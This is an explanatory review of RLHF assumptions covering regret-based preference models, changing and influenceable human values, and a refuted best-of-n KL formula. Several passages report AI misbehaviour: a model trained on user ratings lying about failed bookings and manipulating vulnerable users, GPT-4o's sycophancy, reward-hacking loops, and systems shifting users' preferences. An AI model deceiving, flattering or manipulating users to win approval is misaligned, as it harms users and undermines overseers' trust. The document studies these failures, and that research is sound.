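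The researchers also looked at pairs of clips with the same difference in partial return. People still tended to prefer the clip that improved the van's situation more, which is direct evidence that they considered more than the rewards inside the clip.

The policies the two models learned from these preferences differed less than their predictions did. Knox and colleagues called a policy near-optimal if it scored above 0.9 on a scale where random driving scores 0 and the best possible driving scores 1. The regret model produced near-optimal policies more often with about 18 to 90 preferences, but both models always produced them with about 180 or more. In this task, the wrong assumption mainly increased the number of human judgements needed.

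The researchers tried to give partial return a fair test by collecting a second batch of preferences solely to help that model, which had done worse than random driving without it. But the grid was small and its rules were simple enough to teach. The regret model also assumes that people can recognise optimal behaviour, which is less plausible when they are judging work they could not do themselves.

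### Why the wrong assumption often works

In *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023) found that a developer who assumes partial return when people judge by regret learns the advantage of each action, Q(s, a) − V(s), which is the negative of its regret. The best action in any situation has an advantage of 0, and worse actions have negative advantages.

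If a developer mistakes exact advantages for rewards, the same policies remain optimal. Learning also becomes easier, because the reward indicates whether an action was a mistake before its consequences appear. This helps explain how partial return could poorly describe how people judge behaviour and still be used to train good robots and game players.

Errors in the learned advantages cause the trouble. Suppose a network wrongly gives each step around a four-square loop a score of 0.1 instead of 0 or less. A program that maximises the sum of these scores gains 0.4 per lap and can get a higher total by circling forever than by finishing its task. If every loop has a negative total, the program will instead try to end the task, even when it should keep going.

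Knox and colleagues tested this in 1,080 runs on small grids, using artificial preferences. They compared two methods, one that treats the learned advantages as rewards and one that takes the highest-scoring action in each situation. The methods performed equally well in 1,005 runs. In 73 of the other 75, the total for the best loop correctly predicted which method would do better.

One remedy is to include clips that continue after the task has ended, with zero reward for each extra step. This pushes the best score in each situation towards 0, though not all the way. Christiano and colleagues had avoided the problem by making all their tasks run for a fixed time, though they did so because they worried that when an episode ended would give the program hints about its goal.

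### Learning from regret directly

Regret is harder to use than partial return because it depends on the best possible future behaviour, which a program has to work out again whenever its estimate of the reward changes. Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues (2023), in *Contrastive Preference Learning*, found a way around this. In a version of reinforcement learning that also rewards variety in behaviour, the advantage of an action equals a constant, α, times the logarithm of the probability that the optimal policy gives it. They could therefore replace advantages with the policy's own probabilities. Without discounting, this gives

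P(clip 1 over clip 2) = σ(α × [sum of log π(a|s) over clip 1 − the same sum over clip 2])

Developers can fit the policy π directly to people's choices, with no reward function and no reinforcement learning. Direct preference optimization, which does this for language models, is a special case where the clips are one step long and start from the same situation.

On six simulated robot tasks, the method trained 1.6 times as fast as a standard alternative and used less than a quarter as many parameters. It beat the reinforcement learning methods on five of the six tasks when it had many comparisons per clip. But a program had generated the preferences for these tasks from regret, so the result is little evidence of how people judge behaviour. On four datasets with real human preferences, the method beat the standard one on three and lost on the fourth, scoring 48.3 against 71.6. Hejna and colleagues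 suspect that the person who labelled that dataset was following fixed rules instead of judging by regret.

Marklund and Van Roy (2024) object in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* that regret works only if people understand the environment. Suppose someone wrongly believes that a robot can leave a grid on the left and reappear on the right, next to some treasure. She will prefer a clip in which the robot heads left. A program that models the walls as solid, and models her as knowing this, will infer that she values the left side for its own sake.

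Their alternative is the bootstrapped return, which adds to the partial return whatever future reward the person expects, correctly or not. The program estimates the person's rewards and expectations separately. It recovered the same goal from two simulated people with different beliefs about the walls. It also works if people judge by partial return, because their expected future reward is then always zero. This method needs more data, however. Even on a grid of 25 squares, the program needed about 15,000 comparisons to estimate the rewards accurately when the clips in each pair ended in different places.

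### Fitting people to the model

Developers can also try to make people's judgements fit the model's assumptions. Christiano and colleagues did this in 2017 when they told their contractors, "Only decide on events you actually witness in the clip."

In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025), Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues tested this approach with the delivery game. When they showed people each clip's partial return or regret, people's choices became more consistent with the displayed measure. However, a developer who could calculate either measure would already know the reward function.

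Training people to calculate one of the measures also made them follow the matching model more closely, with ten people in each group. But closer agreement did not always produce a better reward function. The rewards learned from people trained on partial return led to comparatively poor policies, which the researchers attribute to that model's limited ability to identify rewards. When people moved to a new spaceship game, those trained on partial return still followed it more closely than untrained people did. Training on regret made no clear difference there, perhaps because the calculation was tiring.

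In the spaceship game, regret fitted untrained people's choices better than partial return fitted the choices of people trained to use it. Developers who want people to judge by partial return are therefore working against a strong habit.

The simplest intervention was to change the question. Asking "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" instead of "Which path do you prefer?" produced a small but statistically significant shift towards partial return. Asking which path showed better decision-making produced no significant shift towards regret in the same game. With only nine people per group, the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect.

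### Finished answers and unfinished work

Partial return and regret give the same predictions when two clips start in the same situation, both finish the task, and chance plays no part. In that case the starting values are equal and the final values are zero, so only the rewards differ. Suppose the best possible answer to a prompt is worth 4 points, and two complete answers are worth 3 and 1. Their regrets are 1 and 3. The gap is 2 points under either measure, so both models predict that 88% of people will prefer the better answer.

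For this reason, the flaw matters much less for chatbots than for robots and games. Developers usually train reward models on pairs of complete answers to the same prompt. A conversation may continue after an answer, but Knox and colleagues argued in 2023 that regret can account for this too. If annotators consider how a reply will affect the rest of the conversation, its score is already an advantage, and training the chatbot to give the highest-scoring reply is correct. The code is the same whether the score is interpreted as a reward or an advantage. Problems could arise if developers added up these scores over many turns, because each score would already include expectations about later turns.

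The same risk applies to agents, systems that carry out long tasks in many steps, if people judge their unfinished work. Someone comparing two half-written programs will naturally ask which is more likely to end up working. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) shows how a system can exploit such judgements. Suppose reaching a goal earns 100 points but first requires a preparatory step that loses 1 point, and after each success the system waits about 100 steps for another chance. Pursuing the goal then earns about 0.97 points per step on average. But suppose the learned reward assigns the preparatory step 5 points because it usually leads to success. Under that reward, repeating the preparatory step forever earns 5 points per step, compared with about 1.03 for pursuing the goal. The system therefore keeps repeating the preparatory step and actually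 loses 1 point each time.

A similar failure occurred in the 2018 Atari experiments of Ibarz, Leike and colleagues. In Montezuma's Revenge, the player must use a ladder to reach a key, and the trained program stayed at the top of the ladder indefinitely. Researchers had seen such failures with handwritten rewards twenty years earlier, when a simulated cyclist rewarded for getting closer to its goal learned to ride in circles. But the evidence that learned rewards cause the problem still comes from games, and Marklund and colleagues proved it only for their simple example. They expect it when success is hard to repeat and a promising intermediate stage is easy to repeat or prolong.

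Even on long tasks, partial return and regret still agree, apart from the effects of luck, if people compare only finished attempts at the same task. The difference returns when people compare unfinished stretches of work and developers add up the resulting scores. In 2023 Hejna and colleagues knew of no dataset of multi-step preferences for language models, and Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues later wrote that multi-turn interactions were not yet widely used in this kind of training. Developers who collect such judgements could ask people to compare stretches that end at the same point, so that expectations about the future cancel out. They could also use the scores only to choose the next step, without adding them up.

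## Fixed human values

Partial return and regret both score behaviour with a fixed reward function, although people's wishes often change. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) gives the example of Alice, who asks her AI assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to ignore that instruction and order fast food. A method that assumes one fixed reward function for Alice has to treat one of her requests as a mistake.

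### One reward function, written once

Researchers usually describe a reinforcement learning problem as a Markov decision process (MDP), which has four parts:

- a set of states, S, that the world can be in
- a set of actions, A
- a transition function, T(s′ | s, a), which gives the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′
- a reward function, R(s, a, s′)

The aim is to find the policy with the highest expected sum of rewards. The reward function R stays fixed, although actions can change the state. In Lambert's thermostat example, the temperature changes but the target stays at 70°F, so the definition cannot represent an occupant who comes to prefer 66°F.

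Common software has the same structure. In Gymnasium, a public library of reinforcement learning tasks, a program sends an action to the "step" function and gets back a new observation and a single number, the reward. A reward model in RLHF likewise has no input for changes in users' wishes since developers collected the training data.

A fixed reward made sense for the original uses of MDPs. Richard Bellman introduced them in 1957, and early applications included deciding when to replace a machine, where the reward was money. The fixed reward became an assumption about human values only when researchers began to use R to stand for what a person wants.

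### The economists' case for stable tastes

The best-known defence of treating tastes as fixed comes from economics. In *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum* (1977), George Stigler and Gary Becker argued that economists should assume that tastes stay the same over time and are much alike from person to person. Their main reason was methodological, since an economist who can always appeal to a change in taste can explain any behaviour after the fact and therefore predicts nothing. If people buy less butter this year, an economist who says their tastes have changed has no reason to inquire further, whereas one who looks for changes in prices or incomes may find a cause that others can check.

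Stigler and Becker examined cases that seem to contradict the assumption of fixed values. Someone who listens to a lot of classical music usually comes to want more of it. In their account, she values musical enjoyment as much as before, but listening has built up a skill, which they called consumption capital, so each hour now gives her more enjoyment. Suppose an hour of music gives a beginner 1 unit of enjoyment and an experienced listener 3, while an hour of cards gives either of them 2. The beginner plays cards and the experienced listener plays music, though both follow the same unchanging rule of choosing whichever gives more enjoyment. Stigler and Becker gave similar explanations of addiction, custom, advertising and fashion. They accepted that nobody could prove the assumption directly, and defended it by the explanations it produced.

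This is a reasonable strategy for explaining behaviour, though other economists had already modelled changing tastes. Robert Strotz wrote in 1955 about people who abandon their own plans, and Carl Christian von Weizsäcker wrote in 1971 about tastes that depend on past consumption. Little evidence suggests that machine learning researchers adopted fixed values because of Stigler and Becker, and they more likely inherited the assumption when they adopted the MDP.

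The economists' argument also does not carry over easily to a machine that acts on people. Even if the listener's tastes are fixed and only her skill has changed, as an economist can say, a system that maximises her enjoyment can do so by changing her skill, and the theory does not address whether it should.

### Scoring better by changing the person

Carroll and colleagues extended the MDP to make such changes explicit. A Dynamic Reward Markov Decision Process (DR-MDP) adds a set of cognitive states, Θ. A cognitive state, θ, covers everything in a person that affects how she judges outcomes, including her preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each θ has its own reward function, R_θ(s, a, s′), and the transition function becomes

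T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a)

An action can therefore change the person as well as the world.

In one example, a recommender system can show Bob conspiracy theories or leave him alone. Showing them turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and leaving him alone returns him to his original state. The original Bob gives 10 points to being left alone and −100 to seeing the material. As a conspiracy theorist, he gives −100 to being left alone and 100 to seeing it. Bob starts in his original state, and two simple policies earn these totals over ten steps:

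| Who judges the ten steps | Always leave Bob alone | Always show conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| The original Bob | 100 | −1,000 |
| Bob as a conspiracy theorist | −1,000 | 1,000 |
| Bob as he is at each step | 100 | 800 |

If a system collects a reward from Bob at every step, such as a click, and adds the rewards up, it is maximising the totals in the last row. Changing what Bob wants loses it 100 points on the first step and gains it 100 on each of the other nine. The total is 800 points, eight times what it would get by respecting what he wanted.

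Whether influencing Bob earns more depends on how far ahead the system plans. Over two steps, influencing him earns 0 and leaving him alone earns 20. Over three steps, influencing him earns 100 and leaving him alone earns 30. Carroll and colleagues proved this more generally for cases with a single irreversible change in the person. If the changed person would give a higher average reward, a system that maximises rewards as people experience them will bring about the change, provided it plans far enough ahead.

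Planning over a short period does not reliably solve the problem. Clickbait gets a click immediately but reduces the user's trust later, so a system that optimises only for the next click will choose it. Carroll and colleagues note that avoiding clickbait was one of YouTube's motives for exploring longer planning horizons.

A programmer could also model Bob with an ordinary MDP by including his cognitive state in s, much as Stigler and Becker would treat the listener's skill as part of her circumstances. A programmer who then chose the most natural reward, Bob's own judgement at each step, would unknowingly make an ethical choice that again favours turning Bob into a conspiracy theorist.

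### Whose judgement counts

Carroll and colleagues compared eight objectives that make this choice in different ways. They tested the objectives on several small examples, including one adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit. In that example, a character named Derek wants above all to be a poet, although the life would make him unhappy. An assistant could motivate him to become one, and he would then dislike it.

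| Objective | Whose judgement counts | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person at each step | Favours turning Bob into a conspiracy theorist |
| Final reward | The person at the end, looking back | Ignores all earlier objections, so influencing Bob pays even over a single step |
| Initial reward | The person at the start | Can lock people into their old views, and makes Derek an unhappy poet |
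| Natural shifts reward | The person as she would have become without the system | Makes Derek a poet, and gives up on helping people develop better than they would have alone |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person at each step, if the system leaves the course of her preferences unchanged | Often permits only inaction |
| Myopic reward | The person now, judging only the next step | Permits clickbait and makes the system less capable |
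| Privileged reward | One version of the person, which the designers consider correct | Requires the designers to choose, and can still push the person away from that version |
| ParetoUD | Every version of the person | Often permits only inaction |

Pareto-unambiguous desirability (ParetoUD) permits a policy only if every version of the person rates it at least as highly as inaction. Among the policies that pass, it rejects any that could be improved for one version without making another worse off. In Bob's case only inaction passes, because his original self gives inaction the highest possible score. Carroll and colleagues suggest that RLHF resembles the final reward objective, since annotators judge an answer after reading it. A flattering or falsely confident answer can get a better rating by influencing the annotator's judgement.

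Another example suggests that no formula of this kind will work everywhere. Diana is tired and scrolling on her phone, and an AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise. She does not want the nudge, but once energised she is glad of it and wants more. Carroll and colleagues gave Diana the same numbers as Bob, so anyone who thinks the trainer should nudge Diana but the recommender should leave Bob alone needs a reason from outside the mathematics.

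These examples prove that each objective can fail, but not that it usually does. Carroll and colleagues chose the payoffs and assumed that the designer knows every reward function a person might have. They also compared policies with doing nothing, which is hard to define for a news feed that must show something. They find it somewhat reassuring that people can help friends whose wishes change, even without a theory of how to do it.

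### Preferences that people construct

The DR-MDP still assumes that a person has a definite reward function at each moment. Tan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) question this too in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, arguing that people construct preferences from reasons and values. For example, someone with a job offer may have no preference until she has thought about whether the work is worthwhile and how moving would affect her family. Matching an AI system to her preferences assumes that she can rank any two options, and that her preferences do not change over time or depend on context or other people.

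Psychologists have long had evidence that people's preferences can shift. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) reviews experiments in which people favoured a medical treatment more when they read its survival rate than when they read the equivalent death rate. Stated preferences also vary depending on whether people choose between options, rate them or put a price on them. After a choice, people often come to value what they chose more highly, especially if their original preference was weak. An annotator who compares two answers may therefore be forming a preference as well as reporting one.

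Tan and colleagues propose aligning a system with standards for its social role, such as those of a good assistant, which the people affected would negotiate. Such a standard could forbid turning a user into a conspiracy theorist, even if the user would be pleased afterwards. But people would have to agree on the standards, and standards, like values, change.

### Evidence from feeds and chatbots

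The example of Bob depends on the system being able to change him and on its training rewarding it for doing so. Researchers have mostly studied these two conditions separately.

Experiments on whether social media feeds change people's attitudes have had mixed results. Andrew Guess and colleagues studied more than 20,000 Facebook users around the 2020 US election and switched a random group of them from the ranked feed to one that showed the newest posts first. After three months, the switch had made no significant difference to their political attitudes. Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues made a more targeted change during the 2024 campaign, moving hostile partisan posts up or down in the X feeds of 1,256 people. After ten days, feelings towards the other party had shifted slightly, by about two points on a 100-point scale.

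Conversation with a chatbot can have larger effects. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, a 2026 paper by Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero of Google DeepMind, cites an experiment in which short dialogues with an AI system reduced belief in conspiracy theories by 20% on average, and the effect lasted at least two months. This is the reverse of what happened to Bob, and few people would object to it. In *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (2026), 16 of the 27 people who talked to a chatbot that always disagreed with them changed their opinion, compared with 9 of the 29 who talked to a balanced one. Groups this small give only a rough estimate of the effect's size.

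The best recent evidence on preferences concerns whom people turn to for support. In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) worked with OpenAI on a 28-day experiment. They asked people to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day and randomly assigned each person a type of topic. Before and after the experiment, participants said whether they would choose an AI system to discuss personal issues, and whether they would choose a human. They could say yes to both.

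| Assigned topic | Would choose AI, before and after | Would choose a human, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.6% → 43.2% | 82.6% → 72.3% |
| Open-ended | 24.9% → 34.4% | 80.5% → 75.1% |
| Non-personal | 20.2% → 19.0% | 83.1% → 81.6% |

Random assignment makes it likely that the personal conversations caused much of the shift. But the experiment had no group without a chatbot, and it recorded what people said they would do rather than what they did. The analysis included only 981 of the 2,539 people who enrolled. *Long-term Measurements* (2026), a review of such research, lists dropouts, short durations and participants' awareness of being logged among the common weaknesses.

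Stigler and Becker might reply that these participants' tastes never changed and that they had only learned what a chatbot could do. Shi and colleagues have some evidence for this. In their shorter experiments, people rated AI systems as more supportive after a five-minute conversation than they had expected. In the DR-MDP, a changed belief counts as a change in θ, so the model covers both explanations, and the system has the same incentive under either. The distinction matters ethically because informing people is usually more acceptable than trying to change their desires.

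Repeated use seems to change how people see a chatbot more than personalisation does. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) had 992 people seek relationship advice from a chatbot on five consecutive days. The chatbot remembered earlier conversations for one group, had a profile from a survey for another, and had no personal information for a third. How competent, useful and close people found the chatbot changed mainly with repeated exposure, although personalisation did affect how they sought advice and shared information.

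The chatbot's style may matter more. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) examines chatbots that frequently affirm what users already think. After three weeks, users were nearly as likely to seek personal advice from such a chatbot as from close friends and family, and they were less satisfied with their real-world social interactions. Given a choice of styles, most people preferred the sycophantic one because it made them feel understood. Training on users' approval would therefore reward the style that had these effects.

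### Training on users' approval

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested the effects of such training. They took Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model that already had safety training, and repeatedly trained it on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one task, the chatbot tried to book a ticket and got an error that the user could not see. It learned to say that the booking had succeeded, or to talk the user out of the trip.

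The closest match to Bob's case is a task in which users were unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking. The simulation assumed that users who went ahead would enjoy it and then rate the chatbot more highly. The chatbot learned to leave out the risks, and far more users went ahead. In simulated therapy conversations, it learned to encourage harmful behaviour only in users whose background suggested that they were gullible or dependent, even when they made up just 2% of users. It treated everyone else normally, so an average over all users would have hidden the problem.

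Williams and colleagues acknowledge that parts of the set-up are unrealistic, especially the assumption that users who take harmful advice are pleased with it. The experiment shows that this kind of training can produce manipulation, but gives little evidence of how often it happens with real users.

A milder version occurred in a real product. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o, released in ChatGPT on 25 April 2025, that added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. Trial users had liked it, and OpenAI released it even though some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off. The company began withdrawing it three days after the release. OpenAI thinks several changes combined to cause the problem, so the incident does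 not show how much the ratings contributed. Nobody measured whether users' preferences had changed.

### Slow change, retraining and informed preferences

Defenders of the fixed reward can argue that values change too slowly to matter, and this is usually right for a single answer that takes seconds to read. Kanwal and Tran distinguish momentary wants, practical goals, identity and abstract values, and the research they review suggests that abstract values shift mostly over a lifetime or between generations. None of the experiments above shows a change in abstract values. But people's willingness to confide in a chatbot changed within a month, and companies now sell assistants that keep information about their users for much longer than that.

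Tomašev and colleagues built a mathematical model that shows when slow change can still cause trouble. A user's circumstances change at speed v, and she adapts to them at rate w. Her assistant keeps a picture of her values, which it updates at rate λ, and pulls her towards that picture with strength α. In the long run, their equations put the gap between her values and those that would suit her circumstances at

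gap = (v / w) × (1 + α / λ)

Halving the speed of change halves the gap, as defenders of the fixed reward would expect. But a persuasive assistant with an outdated picture of people's values can undo that benefit. If α is 0.8 and λ is 0.1, the gap is nine times what it would be without the assistant. If λ is also 0.8, the gap is only twice as large. The model assumes that assistants pull people towards their past values, so it can show the effects of that pull but not whether it exists.

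Another reply is that developers can retrain their models as values change. Retraining works well when the change has nothing to do with the system, such as a new law or fashion. But if the system has already turned Bob into a conspiracy theorist, new data will show that he wants more conspiracy theories. Carroll and colleagues conclude that regular retraining may confirm the preferences the system produced. To separate the system's influence from other causes, a developer would need to know how similar people changed without the system, and such people become harder to find as more people use it.

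Some philosophers propose a more stable target, which is what a person would want if she were fully informed and thinking clearly. In 2004, Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed a version for AI, based on what people would want if they knew more and thought faster. This approach handles many everyday changes in what people want. Someone who stops ordering a dish after learning that it contains nuts has the same informed preference throughout, and a system that aimed to satisfy that preference would have no reason to keep her ignorant.

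But nobody can observe informed preferences. Roderick Firth, a philosopher whom Carroll and colleagues cite, thought that an ideal judge would have to be omniscient. Inferring informed preferences from ordinary behaviour requires a model of people's mistakes, and Armstrong and Mindermann proved that behaviour alone cannot supply one. Some experiences also change what a person cares about in ways that information cannot convey in advance. The philosopher L. A. Paul calls such experiences transformative, and her best-known example is becoming a parent. It is unclear whether a childless person's informed preferences are those she has now or those she would have as a parent.

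### Proposals in 2026

Recent papers treat changing values as something to manage over time. Kanwal and Tran propose that a system maximise its estimate of a person's well-being only within limits on how it may change her. One limit is on conflict between her short-term wants and deeper commitments, and another is on how far she would later reject what happened. They offer this as a sketch, which leaves open how to measure each quantity and where to set the limits.

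Tomašev and colleagues call the danger value lock-in and propose adaptive alignment, in which an assistant influences a user less when her values no longer suit her circumstances. In their simulations, this helped users recover after a sudden change, particularly when the assistant also updated its model of them faster. The simulated assistant has access to which values suit the new circumstances, which a real assistant would have to estimate.

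Neither proposal is a deployed training method, and no AI company appears to have described training a released model on an objective that represents how its users' values change. Memory and personalisation let a product keep up with users' new wishes, but they do not determine which changes it should avoid causing. After the GPT-4o incident, OpenAI said in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. That could discourage flattery that users come to regret, but in Bob's example influence increases reward only when the horizon is longer. OpenAI also said that it was adding tests for sycophancy to its release process, and its guidelines for model behaviour already discouraged sycophancy. These measures resemble the role-based standards that Tan and colleagues recommend, and a developer can adopt them without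 changing the reward function.

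## A wrong formula for best-of-n sampling

Assumptions about preferences and values are hard to test because nobody can observe either directly. But research on best-of-n sampling relied on a formula that anyone can check with arithmetic, and that formula still spread for more than three years before a paper disproved it.

In best-of-n sampling, a language model writes n answers to the same prompt, a reward model scores them, and the developer keeps the one with the highest score. The method needs no further training of the language model. OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* (2022), a blog post by Jacob Hilton and Leo Gao, reports that best-of-64 outperformed reinforcement learning for WebGPT, a system that answered questions by browsing the web. The drawback is that the model must write 64 answers for every one that the user sees.

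### Reward against divergence

Choosing the best of n answers changes how likely each answer is, so in effect it creates a new policy. Researchers measure how far a new policy π has moved from the starting model π₀ with the KL divergence:

KL(π ‖ π₀) = sum over all answers y of π(y) log(π(y) / π₀(y))

With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. If a model gives two answers a 50% probability each, and the new policy gives them 75% and 25%, the divergence is 0.75 log 1.5 + 0.25 log 0.5, or about 0.13 nats.

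Researchers often plot a policy's reward against its divergence from the starting model. A small divergence suggests that the policy has kept most of the starting model's abilities, so when two methods earn the same reward, researchers usually prefer the one with the smaller divergence. The plots also show when optimising for a higher score starts to make the answers worse. Hilton and Gao used the divergence to measure how much optimisation had taken place.

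Calculating the divergence of best-of-n directly is difficult, because it depends on how likely the model is to write something worse than each possible answer. The formula that became standard requires only n:

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

For n = 8 this gives 1.20 nats, and for n = 1,000 it gives 5.91.

### From a footnote to a standard method

Stiennon and colleagues gave the formula in a footnote to an appendix of their 2020 paper, *Learning to summarize from human feedback*. They wrote that the divergence of a best-of-n policy could be calculated "analytically" this way, but gave no proof or conditions there. They used the formula to compare best-of-n with reinforcement learning and found that, at the same average reward, reinforcement learning had moved further from the starting model.

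Hilton and Gao repeated the formula in an April 2022 post and called it exact, with the caveat that the distribution must have "no point masses". A point mass is a single outcome with a probability above zero. The distribution of a temperature measured with unlimited precision can meet this condition, but every text a language model can write is a point mass. Taken literally, the caveat excludes language models, although Hilton and Gao apply the formula to one in the same post.

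Six months later, the caveat was gone. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, gave the formula without conditions and cited the 2020 appendix for it. In their experiments, a large "gold" reward model stood in for human judges, and they trained smaller reward models on its judgements. They then chose answers with a small model and checked how the gold model scored them. As n grew, the gold score first rose and then fell. They described it with the equation

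gold score = d(α − βd), where d = √KL

and fitted the constants α and β to the results. They had settled on this equation using values of n up to 1,000, then tested it at values up to 60,000, where the formula gives a divergence of about 10 nats. The formula for the divergence therefore became part of a scaling law as well as an axis on a graph.

Three papers from 2023 also used the formula, according to the later refutation. Coste and colleagues studied whether combining several reward models reduces overoptimisation, Go and colleagues built preference models from simpler components, and Scheurer and colleagues trained language models on written feedback.

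The formula was easy to trust. It took almost no computation, and researchers had no exact value to compare it with. It is also correct for continuous distributions.

### Two equally likely answers

In January 2024, Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy*, disproved the formula with a model that has only two possible outputs. Each has a probability of one half, and one has a higher reward than the other. Best-of-n returns the worse output only if all n draws produce it, which happens with probability 1/2ⁿ. The exact divergence is therefore

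KL = log 2 − h(1/2ⁿ), where h(p) = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p)

| n | Formula | Exact divergence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.19 | 0.13 |
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.46 |
| 8 | 1.20 | 0.67 |
| 64 | 3.17 | 0.69 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 0.69 |

With eight draws, the policy already gives the better output 99.6% of the time, so further draws barely change it. The exact divergence never exceeds log 2, about 0.69, but the formula's value grows without limit as the number of draws increases.

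The derivation shows where the mistake comes from. Arrange all possible answers from worst to best along a line of length 1, and give each a segment as long as its probability. Drawing an answer is then the same as picking a random point on the line and reading off the segment it lands in. Best-of-n picks n points and keeps the one furthest to the right. That point lies to the left of position v with probability vⁿ, so its probability density is nvⁿ⁻¹, and its divergence from an evenly spread point is

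∫₀¹ nvⁿ⁻¹ log(nvⁿ⁻¹) dv = log n − (n − 1)/n

This is the correct divergence for the points, but users see only the answers. As n grows, the chosen point keeps moving to the right within the last segment while the answer stays the same. The formula wrongly counts this movement as a change in the policy.

Ignoring movement within segments can only lower the divergence. Beirami and colleagues proved that, for every prompt and every n,

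KL ≤ log n − (n − 1)/n

The expression that earlier papers had treated as the exact value is therefore an upper bound.

### When the formula is nearly exact

If every segment is very short, moving to a different point almost always means moving to a different answer, and the formula is nearly right. Beirami and colleagues made this precise for a model in which no answer has a probability above δ:

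formula − exact divergence ≤ 2n(n − 1)δ

The error is therefore negligible when n²δ is much smaller than 1. If no answer has a probability above one in a million, the formula gives 3.17 nats at n = 64 and is off by at most 0.008 nats. At n = 60,000, δ has to be below about one in 70 billion to guarantee an error under 0.1 nats.

The proof also gives an easier-to-check version of the bound, which equals four times the expected number of identical pairs among the n answers. A researcher who draws many batches of 64 answers and almost never finds the same text twice in a batch can safely use the formula.

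Long answers usually pass this check. If a model writes 50 words and each has a one in two chance of being chosen, the whole text has a probability of about one in a quadrillion. But some prompts have a stock reply, such as a refusal, that the model gives much more often.

The formula badly overstates the divergence when the highest-scoring answer is likely. If that answer has probability ε, the exact divergence cannot exceed log(1/ε). For an answer with a 10% chance, the limit is 2.30 nats, which the formula exceeds from n = 27 onwards. The final version of the paper, *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (2025), tests the formula on Gemma 2, a language model with 9 billion parameters. For prompts with little variety in their answers, such as "What is the capital of France?", the formula was well above the true value by about n = 20. The researchers picked their four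 test prompts by hand, so the results do not show how common such prompts are.

The bound on the error also assumes that no two answers have the same score. Reward models rarely produce ties, but a program that marks solutions to a mathematics problem as right or wrong often does. Suppose a model solves a problem half the time, and best-of-n picks at random among the correct solutions. However long or varied the solutions are, selection changes only the chance that the chosen one is correct. The exact divergence is therefore the same as in the two-output example, 0.67 nats at n = 8, and it never exceeds about 0.69.

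A formula for how often best-of-n beats a single ordinary answer has a similar condition. If every answer is improbable, the win rate is close to n/(n + 1), because the best of n + 1 answers is equally likely to be any of them. With eight draws that is 89%. But in the two-output example the win rate never exceeds 75%, because half the time the ordinary answer is already the better output, and best-of-n can then only tie, which counts as half a win. Gui and colleagues published the formula in 2024 and derived it for models whose outputs all have a vanishingly small probability. Beirami and colleagues showed that for other models this formula, too, is an upper bound.

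### How much the published curves would change

The published curves for long answers scored by a reward model are probably close to correct. Stiennon and colleagues used summaries of Reddit posts, and a model seldom writes the same summary twice word for word. The risk of error is greater for Gao and colleagues, who used a broad range of instructions and much larger values of n. Suppose a tenth of their prompts behaved like the two-output example and the formula was exact for the rest. At n = 1,000, the average divergence would be 5.39 nats instead of 5.91, an error of about 9%.

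A correction would shift the points on these graphs to the left without changing their height, because the researchers measured the rewards and used the formula only for the divergence. The finding that the gold score rises and then falls as n grows would therefore stand. The fitted values of α and β could change, as might the shape of the best-fitting curve.

The error also makes best-of-n look worse in comparisons with other methods. Both the 2020 paper and Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning moved further from the starting model than best-of-n did. Since the formula can only overstate the divergence of best-of-n, the real difference is at least as large as they reported. Beirami and colleagues therefore call the published trade-offs conservative. A developer who needs a guarantee that a policy has not moved too far can still rely on the formula, because an upper bound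 is enough.

The error matters more if someone uses a curve to decide how much optimisation is safe. If quality starts to fall at n = 1,000, the formula gives a divergence of 5.91 nats at that point, but the true value may be lower. Anyone who took 5.91 nats as a limit would then allow too much optimisation. Gao and colleagues warned against using divergence to compare the amount of optimisation between methods, which should discourage people from applying a best-of-n limit to reinforcement learning.

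The formula's error is likely to be larger for short outputs, such as multiple-choice answers, labels, yes-or-no replies and brief factual answers, and for pass-or-fail scoring. Settings that make a model less random increase the error, because they make its most probable answers even more probable. Larger errors are also likely with blockwise best-of-n, which chooses among several continuations after every few words. Its divergence is at most the formula's value multiplied by the number of blocks, but this limit can be far too high because short blocks often repeat.

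Beirami and colleagues offer a replacement that uses the starting model's probability for the chosen answer as well as n. In the two-output example with n = 8, it gives 0.672, while the exact value is 0.668 and the old formula gives 1.204. They have not proved that its average is never too low, but they found no exception in tens of thousands of random numerical tests. Its estimates can vary a lot between samples when a rare answer has the highest score.

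Ahmad Beirami himself co-wrote one of the papers whose trade-offs they say relied on the old formula, a 2024 paper on blockwise best-of-n by Mudgal and colleagues. The refutation appeared at ICML, a leading machine learning conference, in July 2025, almost five years after the footnote and 18 months after the preprint.

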